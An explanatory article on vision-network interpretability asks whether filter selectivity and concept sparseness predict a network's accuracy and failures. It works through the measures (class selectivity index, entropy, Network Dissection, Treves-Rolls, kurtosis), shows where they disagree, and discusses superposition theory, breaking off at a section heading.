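# Do filter selectivity and concept sparseness predict a vision network's accuracy and failures?

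## Filters, concepts and the question

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into categories by passing them through layers of small pattern detectors called filters. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, and nobody chooses what each one should detect. Filter selectivity is how narrow a range of things a single filter responds to. Concept sparseness is how few filters carry a single visual property, such as a black crown on a bird. In *Semantic Network Interpretation*, Guo and Farrell proposed measuring both and relating them to how well a network performs.

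### One photograph through a network

A male American goldfinch in summer has a yellow body, black wings and a black crown. A computer stores a photograph of one as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The networks that Guo and Farrell examined include ResNet-18, an 18-layer design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its standard form takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers.

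The first layer has 64 filters. Each has a 7-by-7 square of weights for each of the three colours, or 147 weights. The computer lays the filter over one spot of the photograph, multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means the spot resembles the pattern in the weights. The computer then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole photograph. The sums form a 112-by-112 grid called the filter's activation map. First-layer filters often detect edges at a particular angle or contrasts between opposing colours, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). On the goldfinch, one such filter might give high values along the border between the black crown and the yellow face.

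The network then applies a non-linearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without a non-linearity, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing. ReLU also makes a map easy to read, because the values are positive where the pattern occurs and zero elsewhere.

Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In an example from Li and colleagues, a block containing 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a single 6. The exact position of the pattern matters less afterwards. ResNet-18 has one max-pooling step near the start, which reduces the maps to 56 by 56.

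Filters in later layers work on the maps of the layer before instead of on pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as edges that form a curve or curves that form an eye. *Residual Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how the layers are arranged in four stages. At the start of each stage after the first, the maps halve in height and width while the number of filters doubles. The goldfinch ends up as 512 maps of 7 by 7 values each. "Residual" refers to shortcuts that add the input of each pair of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

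Each of those 49 values depends on much more than one small square of the photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that most or all of the picture can affect a single value in a network like this. A filter that responds whenever a bird has a black crown may therefore be using information from the wings, the posture or the branch.

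In the last pooling step the computer averages each 7-by-7 map into one number. Seven values of 7 among zeros average to 1, and so do 49 values of 1, which means that a small strong response and a broad weak one look the same from here on. The photograph has become a list of 512 numbers, a(1) to a(512), one per filter. A linear classifier turns them into a score for every category c:

score(c) = b(c) + w(1,c)·a(1) + w(2,c)·a(2) + … + w(512,c)·a(512)

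The weights w and the constants b come from training, like the weights in the filters. A network that distinguishes 200 bird species computes 200 such scores and predicts the species with the highest score. Each filter in the last layer thus affects the prediction only through its one average and its 200 weights, which is a good reason to begin with the last layer when asking what filters represent.

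According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers took over from 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a long list of numbers for each patch. Each position in that list is a unit too. Its values across the patches form a grid much like an activation map, and researchers can average and tabulate them and apply the same measures.

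### Classes and concepts

A class, such as "American goldfinch", is a label the network learns to predict. A concept, such as "black crown", is a visual property that people can name, and it may not be among the network's training labels. Many species have black crowns, and a goldfinch has many other properties, so neither the class nor the concept determines the other.

The standard dataset for this subject, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, an annotator has marked which of 312 attributes are present. Concepts can separate species that look alike. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses six concepts to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow: yellow eyebrow, yellow chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest.

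Photographs of the same species can show different features. The female goldfinch has no black crown, and the male loses his in winter. A leaf may cover the head, or the bird may face away. Many researchers nevertheless use a simplified version of CUB in which all photographs of a species share one list of concepts, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues compared these lists with the annotations for individual photographs and found that they disagreed on roughly one in five image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotation, since only one person marked each photograph, and some comes from hidden body parts and variation within a species. Researchers testing whether a filter responds to black crowns therefore have to decide which of the two sets of annotations to trust.

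One reason to expect a filter to match a concept is that researchers have repeatedly found units that seem to. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network to recognise types of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labelling any objects. They showed people the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a given unit and asked what the regions had in common. For many units, the common theme was an object. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a unit that responds to airplanes in a network whose labels covered only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway".

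The other part is that such a match would help explain the network's scores and mistakes. If filter 12 meant "black crown" and filter 40 meant "yellow breast", the formula for the goldfinch's score would show how much the crown and the breast each contributed. When the network made a mistake, someone could look up which term had caused it. Guo and Farrell liken this to a compiler that highlights a syntax error in a program. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went further in *Zoom In* and hoped to read whole networks this way, with a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

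There were reasons from the start to doubt that single filters would match the concepts people name. Zhou and colleagues observed that people divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because those parts have functions and names, but the parts most useful for recognition could be quite different. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a feature shared by all three but found none, and they call such units polysemantic. When many units are polysemantic and each concept also involves many units, researchers say the network has a distributed representation. Knowing what one filter responds to then explains little, because the meaning depends on the combination of units.

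### Selectivity and sparseness in one table

The table below illustrates the relation between filters and concepts, using invented numbers for four filters and four concepts. Each entry is a filter's average response to a concept, under any chosen measure of response.

| Filter | Black crown | Yellow breast | Striped breast | Long bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
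| F3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each row shows how selective a filter is. F1 responds only to black crowns, so it is as selective as a filter can be. F2 responds about equally to everything, so it is hardly selective.

Reading down a column gives the sparseness of a concept. If a response of 5 or more counts as carrying a concept, all four filters carry "black crown", which makes it the least sparse concept in the table. Only F2 carries "striped breast", which is very sparse. Guo and Farrell express concept sparseness as the number of filters that carry the concept, so a higher figure means a *less* sparse concept.

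Filter selectivity and concept sparseness are separate properties, and the table shows that one can occur without the other. The concept that F1 represents cleanly is spread over all four filters, and the sparse concept "striped breast" is in the least selective filter.

Selectivity also depends on what the columns stand for. If they are species instead of concepts, F1 may look unselective, because terns, some finches and many other birds have black crowns. A filter that responded only to male goldfinches in summer would look perfectly selective for a class, but it would respond to a black crown, a yellow breast and black wings together. Studies of class selectivity and concept selectivity are easy to confuse, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

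Neuroscientists had already made tables like this, with individual images in place of concepts. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) describes one with the responses of 674 monkey neurons to 806 images. A neuron's selectivity, also called lifetime sparseness, is calculated from its responses to all the images. Population sparseness is calculated from all the neurons' responses to one image, and is high when few neurons respond to it. It differs from concept sparseness because one image can show several concepts. The goldfinch photograph shows a crown, a breast, wings and a bill, so many filters could respond to it even if each concept had just one filter of its own.

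### Accuracy, errors and the tools for studying them

Test accuracy is the share of images not used in training that a network labels correctly. A network that labels 800 of 1,000 such photographs correctly has a test accuracy of 80 per cent. The 200 errors count equally, whether or not they have anything in common. A failure pattern is a group of errors that share a cause or a visual property. For example, the network might mislabel most goldfinches that lack a black crown.

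Patterns like that often become apparent under distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is tested on. If the training photographs show goldfinches in summer and the new ones come from a winter feeder, accuracy can drop sharply even though the species are the same.

Ablation is one of three tools that recur in research on what units do. It means silencing units in a trained network to see what performance is lost. Bau and colleagues force a unit's output to zero without retraining the network or changing anything else in it.

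A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the features of a frozen network to test what information those features contain. For example, they might train a probe on the 512 averages for each photograph to predict whether the bird has a black crown. If the probe succeeds, the features contain that information, though the network's own classifier may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope these features will match concepts better than the original units do. For example, a unit that responds to both cats and cars might be split into one feature for cats and another for cars. These features can replace filters as the rows of the table.

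### What it would mean to predict accuracy and failures

A claim that selectivity or sparseness "predicts" performance can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that the measure correlates with accuracy across networks, that changing the measure in a network changes its accuracy, or that the measure helps identify which images a network will get wrong.

Filter selectivity can correlate with accuracy without causing it. Suppose someone trains twenty networks on the same bird photographs, some for ten passes and some for a hundred, and the networks trained longer are both more accurate and more selective. Average selectivity then correlates with accuracy, and it might help in choosing between two of these networks when no test images are available. But longer training may have produced both, so forcing the filters of a ten-pass network to become more selective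 might leave its accuracy unchanged or lower it.

Now suppose the intervention does work, and accuracy on 1,000 test photographs rises from 80 to 82 per cent. The network still gets 180 photographs wrong. Average selectivity cannot distinguish these from the other 820, because it is a single number for the whole network.

Selectivity could also matter even if it did not correlate with accuracy across networks. If all twenty networks had nearly the same selectivity, no correlation could show up among them, even if changing a network's selectivity would greatly change its accuracy. Checking filters on individual photographs might also predict errors well when average selectivity doesn't predict which networks are accurate. If a network mislabels goldfinches whenever its black-crown filters stay at zero, checking those filters would flag many of the errors in advance.

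Ablating a unit is a causal intervention, but it tests only how far the trained network depends on that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that this does not show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the network was trained with the unit present. Redundancy can also make the results misleading. If F1 in the table above is silenced, "black crown" still reaches the classifier through F2, F3 and F4. Accuracy might barely change, but that would not show that black crowns don't matter to the network.

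## How selectivity and sparseness are measured

A measure of selectivity reduces one row of the filter-concept table to a single number, and a measure of concept sparseness does the same for a column. There are several ways to do either, and they can rank the same units in opposite orders. Take three invented units in a network with four classes. Their average responses to the classes are:

- unit A: 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1
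- unit B: 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0
- unit C: 0.01, 0, 0, 0

Unit A responds strongly to one class and weakly to all the others. Unit B responds equally to two classes, and unit C hardly fires.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted this index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). For a filter, the calculation starts by averaging the activation map of each image into one number. Averaging those numbers over the images of each class gives the class means. If μ(max) is the highest class mean and μ(rest) is the mean response to all the other classes, then

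index = (μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

Unit A scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Unit B's responses to its other three classes average 0.3, so it scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. Unit C scores 1.0, the maximum, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two means and not on how strongly the unit responds.

The index also depends on the number of classes. If a unit responds equally to k of n classes and not at all to the rest, its index is (n − k) / (n + k − 2). A unit that responds equally to two classes therefore scores 0.5 with four classes, 0.8 with ten and 0.998 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A unit that responds equally to 100 ImageNet classes still scores 0.82, so an average index of 0.8 means something quite different on ImageNet than on a ten-class dataset.

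Morcos and colleagues pointed out another weakness, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's response reduces uncertainty about the class, and got qualitatively similar results.

Other researchers use the same name for modified formulas. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies one to CLIP networks, which learn to match images with captions. This version compares the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, including the preferred one, and uses absolute values in the denominator because some outputs can be negative. Unit A then scores 0.5 instead of 0.8. The highest possible score for n classes is about (n − 1) / (n + 1), or 0.6 for four classes, though negative class means can push it higher.

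### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Dividing a unit's responses by their total turns them into shares p(1), p(2) and so on, and the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has the whole share and 2 bits when four classes have equal shares, so low entropy means high selectivity. Unit C has an entropy of 0 bits, unit B has 1 bit and unit A has 1.21 bits. By this measure, B is more selective than A, the reverse of their order on the index. Unit A's weak responses to three classes add substantially to its entropy but barely lower its index.

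If those weak responses are noise, the index gives the more sensible order. If later layers use them, the entropy does.

Guo and Farrell apply the formula to a filter-attribute distribution, a set of probabilities over visual attributes that they estimate for each filter. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had earlier used entropy over classes. They studied AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. For each filter, they collected the class labels of all map positions where the response exceeded a threshold and calculated the entropy of those labels. Repeating this for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the filter's score.

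Small decisions in this procedure change the result. Agrawal and colleagues measured how much more selective units became after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new dataset. For the most selective tenth of units in fc7, the entropy score fell by about 5 per cent when they counted each label once and by about 21 per cent when they weighted labels by the strength of the unit's response.

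### Overlap with labelled regions

The index and the entropy use one label per image, so they cannot show which part of the image a filter responds to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead compared activation maps with labels for individual pixels. They combined several datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels outline a region, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

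The method has three steps. For each filter, Bau and colleagues found the activation value that the filter exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the labelled image and marked the pixels where the value reached that threshold. Then they compared the marked pixels with the region labelled for a concept:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

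Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that are in both the filter's area and the concept's area, divided by the number that are in at least one of them, with pixels counted over the whole dataset. If a filter marks 1,000 pixels, black crowns cover 2,000, and 500 pixels are in both areas, the IoU is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2.

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it gets the label of the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. The cut-off is low, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable.

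The 0.5 per cent threshold works poorly for large concepts. Broden gives every pixel a colour label. If black covered 20 per cent of all pixels, a filter that marked only black pixels could reach an IoU of only about 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, too low to count as a black detector. The threshold also hides what a filter does on ordinary images. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that the best single filter for a concept often marks nothing in an image that contains it. Such misses lower the IoU for the whole dataset, but the IoU doesn't show how many images the filter missed.

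Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels by showing people 15 highlighted image patches per unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. For the conv5 units that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

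They also replaced the 256 filters of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of the same filters, using a rotation that later layers can exactly undo. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, but the network could still classify images exactly as before. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy and very different scores, so good accuracy doesn't guarantee filters that match concepts. Nobody trained the rotated network, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces such pairs.

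### Sparseness over images and over units

Neuroscientists often use the Treves-Rolls measure, which divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

S = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)

For unit A the mean response is 0.3 and the mean square is 0.21, so S = 0.09 / 0.21 = 0.43. Lower values mean sparser responses. A unit that responds equally to k of n classes and not to the others scores k/n, so S can be read as the fraction of classes that a unit effectively responds to.

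Excess kurtosis is an alternative that measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme values. With m as the mean response,

excess kurtosis = mean of (r − m)⁴ / (mean of (r − m)²)² − 3

It is 0 when a unit's responses follow a bell curve and high when the unit stays near its average for most images but responds very differently to a few. Subtracting the mean removes any constant background response, so units A and C get the same value.

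| Unit | Class means | Selectivity index | Entropy (bits) | Treves-Rolls | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.21 | 0.43 | −0.67 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| C | 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.67 |

High values of the index and the kurtosis indicate selectivity, as do low values of the other two measures. Unit C, which hardly fires, is the most selective, or tied for most selective, on all four. The possible range again depends on the number of classes or images. The excess kurtosis of four values cannot exceed −0.67, whereas a unit that responded to exactly one of 806 images would score about 801.

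The same formulas can describe a unit across images (lifetime sparseness) or an image across units (population sparseness), and the two values can be very different. Suppose four units all respond with a 1 to the first of four images and with a 0 to the other three. Each unit has a Treves-Rolls value of 0.25, the sparsest possible. But the first image activates all four units equally, so its population value is 1, the least sparse possible. The population value is undefined for the other three images because the formula would divide by zero. If each unit responded to a different image instead, every lifetime and population value would be 0.25.

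Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compared selectivity and sparseness in networks and in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain that is important for recognising objects. The monkey data were the recordings described earlier, of 674 neurons and 806 images. Tripp showed approximately the same images to AlexNet and to VGG-16, a deeper network, and took 674 units from each of the last three layers of each network. Population sparseness, measured like selectivity by excess kurtosis, was higher than selectivity in the monkey neurons but lower than selectivity in all six network layers.

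Population sparseness was similar in the networks and the neurons, so the reversal came mainly from the networks' higher selectivity, which Tripp attributes to units that fired very rarely. The choice of units may have contributed, since Tripp took the 674 with the highest peak responses in each layer, and kurtosis is very sensitive to a few high values. The images were also small objects on plain grey backgrounds, unlike the photographs the networks had trained on. The comparison still shows that high selectivity can occur without equally high population sparseness.

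Activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero, is the simplest measure. It cannot separate the two invented cases with four units and four images, because 12 of the 16 responses are zero in both. In AlexNet, Agrawal and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of responses were non-zero in the first layer, about 28 per cent in conv5 and 16 per cent in fc6. They measured some layers, including the first and conv5, after max pooling, which raises the non-zero share because a pooled value is zero only if every value in its neighbourhood is zero.

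Counting zeros ignores the strength of the responses, but in later layers this loses little useful information. Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive response with a 1 and trained linear classifiers on the result, scoring them by mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 100. The score fell from 74.1 to 73.7 for fc7, from 65.6 to 60.8 for conv5, and from 25.1 to 17.7 for the first layer. ReLU produces exact zeros, but many transformers use a smoother function that rarely does, so researchers have to choose how small a value counts as inactive.

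### How many filters a concept needs

One way to measure concept sparseness is to count the filters a classifier needs. Agrawal and colleagues first looked for single filters that could identify a class. A true cat filter, for example, would fire for all cats and nothing else. In conv5, they found filters that came close for only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat.

They then counted how many filters each of 20 object classes needed. They reduced every activation map in conv5 to its maximum, which gave 256 numbers per object, and trained a linear classifier to recognise the class. They ranked the filters by the absolute value of their weights. Finally, they trained new classifiers on only the top filter, then the top two, three, five and so on, and compared each with the classifier that used all 256.

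Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result by saying that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters to reach at least 90 per cent of full performance, but the number varies widely. Before fine-tuning, "person" needed 15 filters, "cat" 20, "bird" 80, and "cow" and "sofa" 100 each. Reaching half of full performance took only one filter for "person", two for "cat" and 15 for "bird". A concept can therefore look sparse or widely distributed depending on the performance required. The counts are also coarse because Agrawal and colleagues tested no number of filters between 50 and 80.

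Although the selection is described as greedy, it ranked the filters only once. If two filters carry the same information, both can rank high even though the second adds nothing. A smaller set might have done equally well, so the counts are best read as upper limits on the number of filters needed.

Fong and Vedaldi extended the method from object classes to the concepts in Broden. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter and used the weighted sum either to decide whether an image contains the concept (classification) or to mark where it is (segmentation). To classify with fewer filters, they kept only those with the largest weights and trained again. For most categories of concept, classification stopped improving by about 50 of the 256 filters in conv5, and for scenes it was close to its best with about 15.

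The counts were different for segmentation, where performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance on materials and parts got worse with more filters, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to unstable training on difficult concepts. So the low count for parts doesn't necessarily mean that few filters encode them.

Learned combinations of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 88 per cent of concepts in conv5 at classification and 76 per cent at segmentation. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects. In classification, 103 of the 133 exceptions had 20 examples or fewer. Even colours, which seem simple enough for one filter, improved by up to four times with a combination. Gains were roughly five- to six-fold in networks trained without human labels and two- to four-fold in ordinary ones,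 which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters.

Individual filters also responded to more than one concept. One filter in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In segmentation, about 15 per cent of first-layer filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts, while many filters in other layers were not the best for any. Some sharing is unavoidable when 256 filters have to represent more than a thousand concepts.

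Guo and Farrell count the filters that carry a concept, whereas Agrawal and colleagues and Fong and Vedaldi count the filters a classifier needs. If a layer had 100 identical black-crown filters, a classifier would need only one of them, so the concept would look extremely sparse by the second count even though 100 filters carry it. The difference also matters for predicting failures, because a concept is fragile if it depends on one filter but not if it has 100 copies.

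### When the measures disagree

In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), Gale, Blything and colleagues applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They calculated the class selectivity index and precision, which is the share of a unit's 100 most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. They also introduced top-class selectivity, the share of one class's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other class.

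The average index was 0.49 in conv5, 0.84 in fc6 and 0.85 in fc7. Average precision in the same layers was only 9.6, 12.1 and 15.4 per cent, and average top-class selectivity was below 0.25 per cent in all three. The later layers would seem to consist largely of class detectors if judged only by the index, and to contain none if judged only by top-class selectivity.

One unit in fc6 seemed to be an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, which made up 95 of its 100 most activating images. But its most common response to a Monarch was zero, which occurred for 72 Monarch photographs, or 5.8 per cent of them. Although a strong response from this unit is good evidence of a Monarch, the lack of a response is poor evidence that there isn't one. The network classified all 72 photographs correctly, so a filter's failure to activate does not necessarily mean the network will make an error.

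The index can also be high for a unit that responds strongly to many classes. Gale and colleagues recalculated it for each unit's *second* favourite class and got almost the same averages (0.46, 0.82 and 0.83). One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14 per cent. The formula makes such results likely with 1,000 classes, because strong responses to a few dozen of the other 999 classes barely raise their average.

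Tests on invented data showed that the selectivity index can be too high or too low. A unit that responds to only one image of one class gets an index of 1, the same as a unit that responds to every image of that class and to nothing else. A unit that responds strongly to all classes but always slightly more to one gets 0.06, even though its response identifies that class perfectly.

Gale and colleagues also found faults in their own measure. An output unit for goldfinches had a top-class selectivity of only 8.4 per cent, although almost all goldfinch photographs activated it more than most other photographs did. A few strong responses to other classes had lowered the score. They concluded that the field needed new measures. A follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), added Network Dissection to the comparison and again reported that estimates differed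 between measures.

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have higher or lower class selectivity. In an appendix, they report that precision moved in the same direction as the class selectivity index, except in one network that they had pushed strongly towards high selectivity. They rejected another measure, top-class selectivity, because it depends on the accuracy of the network's outputs and so is unsuitable for testing whether selectivity affects accuracy.

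That objection is fair for the measure as Gale and colleagues calculated it, because they used only correctly classified images, but the same calculation could include all images. The check against precision supports the direction of the changes, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because a unit that often fails to respond to Monarchs was counted as a Monarch detector on the basis of its precision.

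Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found similar disagreement when they compared four measures of face selectivity in a VGG-16 network that recognised both faces and objects. An index with the same form as the class selectivity index identified up to 20 per cent of individual units as face-selective, while the other three identified at most 3 per cent. For whole filters, d-prime, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the responses, identified the most, up to 35 per cent. Averaging each activation map gave fewer selective filters than taking its maximum.

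Lado and Dobs used each of four measures to choose 96 filters, then trained classifiers to identify individual faces from each set. Accuracy was similar for all four measures, so the chosen sets can contain similar information even when the measures differ on which filters are selective.

### Comparing one network with another

Comparing networks raises problems that don't arise within a single layer, such as how to account for layers of different widths. Suppose a network has a layer of 64 filters with an average selectivity index of 0.2 and a layer of 512 filters with an average of 0.6. Averaging over all the filters gives 0.56, while averaging the two layer means gives 0.4. Leavitt and Morcos average the layer means so that wide layers don't dominate. Both methods are valid, but studies that use different ones can report different selectivity for the same network.

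Width affects counts even more directly. Thirty filters are nearly half of a layer with 64 and about 6 per cent of a layer with 512. Copying every filter in a layer and halving the outgoing weights would leave the network's behaviour unchanged but double the number of filters that carry each concept. Dividing by the width corrects for such copies, but it can't correct for the limit on how many concepts Network Dissection can detect. Each filter gets at most one label, so a layer with 64 filters can never have detectors for more than 64 concepts.

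The list of concepts can also distort the scores. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a filter that clearly matches a concept missing from Broden still gets a poor score. A network trained on birds could have hundreds of precise filters for plumage and look uninterpretable on a list made for streets and kitchens. Adding finer distinctions to the list can cause a different problem. If "black crown", "black forehead" and "black nape" are separate entries, a filter that responds to black heads in general has an entropy of up to 1.58 bits. Merging the three into "black head" lowers the entropy to 0, with no change in the filter.

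Dead units, which output zero for every image, also distort the averages. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator of the index, so a dead unit scores 0 instead of the undefined 0/0. Suppose every unit in a layer has an index of 0.4 and 60 per cent of its activations are zero. If a quarter of the units die and the others stay the same, the average index drops to 0.3 and the share of zeros rises to 70 per cent, so the layer looks less selective and more sparse.

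When Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, to be more selective, the proportion of dead units rose as they increased the pressure toward selectivity. At high settings, average selectivity no longer rose consistently. Excluding dead units from the average made the relationship between pressure and selectivity more regular.

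## What theory predicts

A layer with one filter per concept is easy to interpret, but it can't represent more concepts than it has filters. If recognising birds takes thousands of concepts, an accurate network has to represent them with combinations of filters, and the individual filters will look unselective.

### Counting combinations

The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so it could represent 512 concepts with one filter each. If each concept were instead represented by a set of three filters that respond together, there would be 512 × 511 × 510 / 6 = 22,238,720 possible sets, and each filter would belong to 130,305 of them.

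A network could use all of these sets only if every image showed a single concept. Suppose a goldfinch photograph shows four concepts whose sets have no filters in common. Twelve filters respond, and they form 220 possible sets of three. All 220 are fully active, but only four belong to concepts in the photograph. A network that used every possible set would therefore detect 216 concepts that aren't there. If it used only 10,000 sets, picked at random, it would make a false detection in about one in ten such photographs.

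Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, derive a similar ceiling for sparse autoencoders by counting the sets of units of every permitted size. With 512 units, there are 22,370,048 sets of one, two or three. They warn that this count is only an upper limit, because different sets of units don't necessarily respond to different inputs.

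Concepts that share filters cause errors, called interference, even when only one of them is present. If "black crown" uses filters 1, 2 and 3 and "black nape" uses filters 1, 2 and 4, a bird with only a black nape produces two-thirds of the full response for a black crown. Each concept has a direction, which is a list of how strongly each filter responds to it, and two concepts interfere unless their directions are at right angles. A layer of 512 filters has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

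How much interference a network can tolerate depends on how many concepts occur together. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear readout to work for every combination of active features, the network's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Doubling the concepts per photograph from four to eight would then require almost four times as many filters.

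### When concepts share a unit

Representing more features than there are dimensions is known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when it occurs by training very small networks on artificial data, where they knew the true features in advance. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

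h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss weights errors on important features more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

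A simplified case shows why rarity matters. Suppose one unit has to store two equally important concepts, each present (1) with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). The network could store only the first and always guess p for the second, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could store both, with a black crown moving the unit to +1 and a yellow breast moving it to −1. Two ReLUs then recover either concept perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, their effects cancel out and the network misses both, so the average squared error is 2p².

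For p = 0.1, dropping a concept gives a loss of 0.09 and sharing the unit gives a loss of 0.02. For p = 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 0.5. Sharing is better whenever p is below one-third. Elhage and colleagues also found an abrupt switch between strategies in a version with graded features and unequal importance.

The unit in this example can go below zero, but a filter followed by a ReLU can't. Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a ReLU on the hidden units, using ten features and five units. When features were present at least half the time, every unit carried one feature. When they were present 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features kept their own units and the next three shared the remaining two. Below about 8 per cent, every unit carried several features. At 4 per cent or less, each feature had a different pair of units, using all ten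 possible pairs. In this model, rarer features had *less* sparse codes because each was carried by two units instead of one.

Important features were the last to share units. In another experiment, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 units. At intermediate levels of rarity, the units for the most important features mostly represented nothing else. Many other units gave a large weight to one main feature and small weights to secondary features. Their strongest responses came almost entirely from the main feature, so a measure based on a unit's top images, such as precision, would make them look more selective than they are.

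These results suggest that forcing each filter in a vision network to carry a single concept, without making the layer wider, should reduce accuracy. The network would have to drop concepts it could otherwise have stored, though accuracy would fall only slightly if those concepts were unimportant.

Comparing networks of different widths may give a different answer. Elhage and colleagues found that when features greatly outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. A wider network would then represent more concepts and could be more accurate, but its units would be no more selective. Selectivity should rise with width only once the network has nearly enough units for all the useful concepts.

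Superposition also suggests where errors might occur. If "black crown" and "yellow breast" share a filter because they rarely appear together in the training photographs, the network could misclassify a bird that has both. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), expected interference depends on both how much the features' directions overlap and how often the other features occur. A concept that was rare in training but is common in new photographs could therefore cause far more interference than it did in training.

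Elhage and colleagues also found that the more features their small networks stored per dimension, the more vulnerable the networks were to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Training against such attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took unreasonably large attacks. If the same holds in real networks, those with more selective units could be more robust but less accurate on unaltered inputs.

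Elhage and colleagues caution that this prediction may not hold. The features in their models mostly occurred independently of one another, whereas a male goldfinch's black crown reliably comes with black wings. Their models also had to reconstruct their whole input, which a bird classifier doesn't need to do.

### Why an intermediate level might be best

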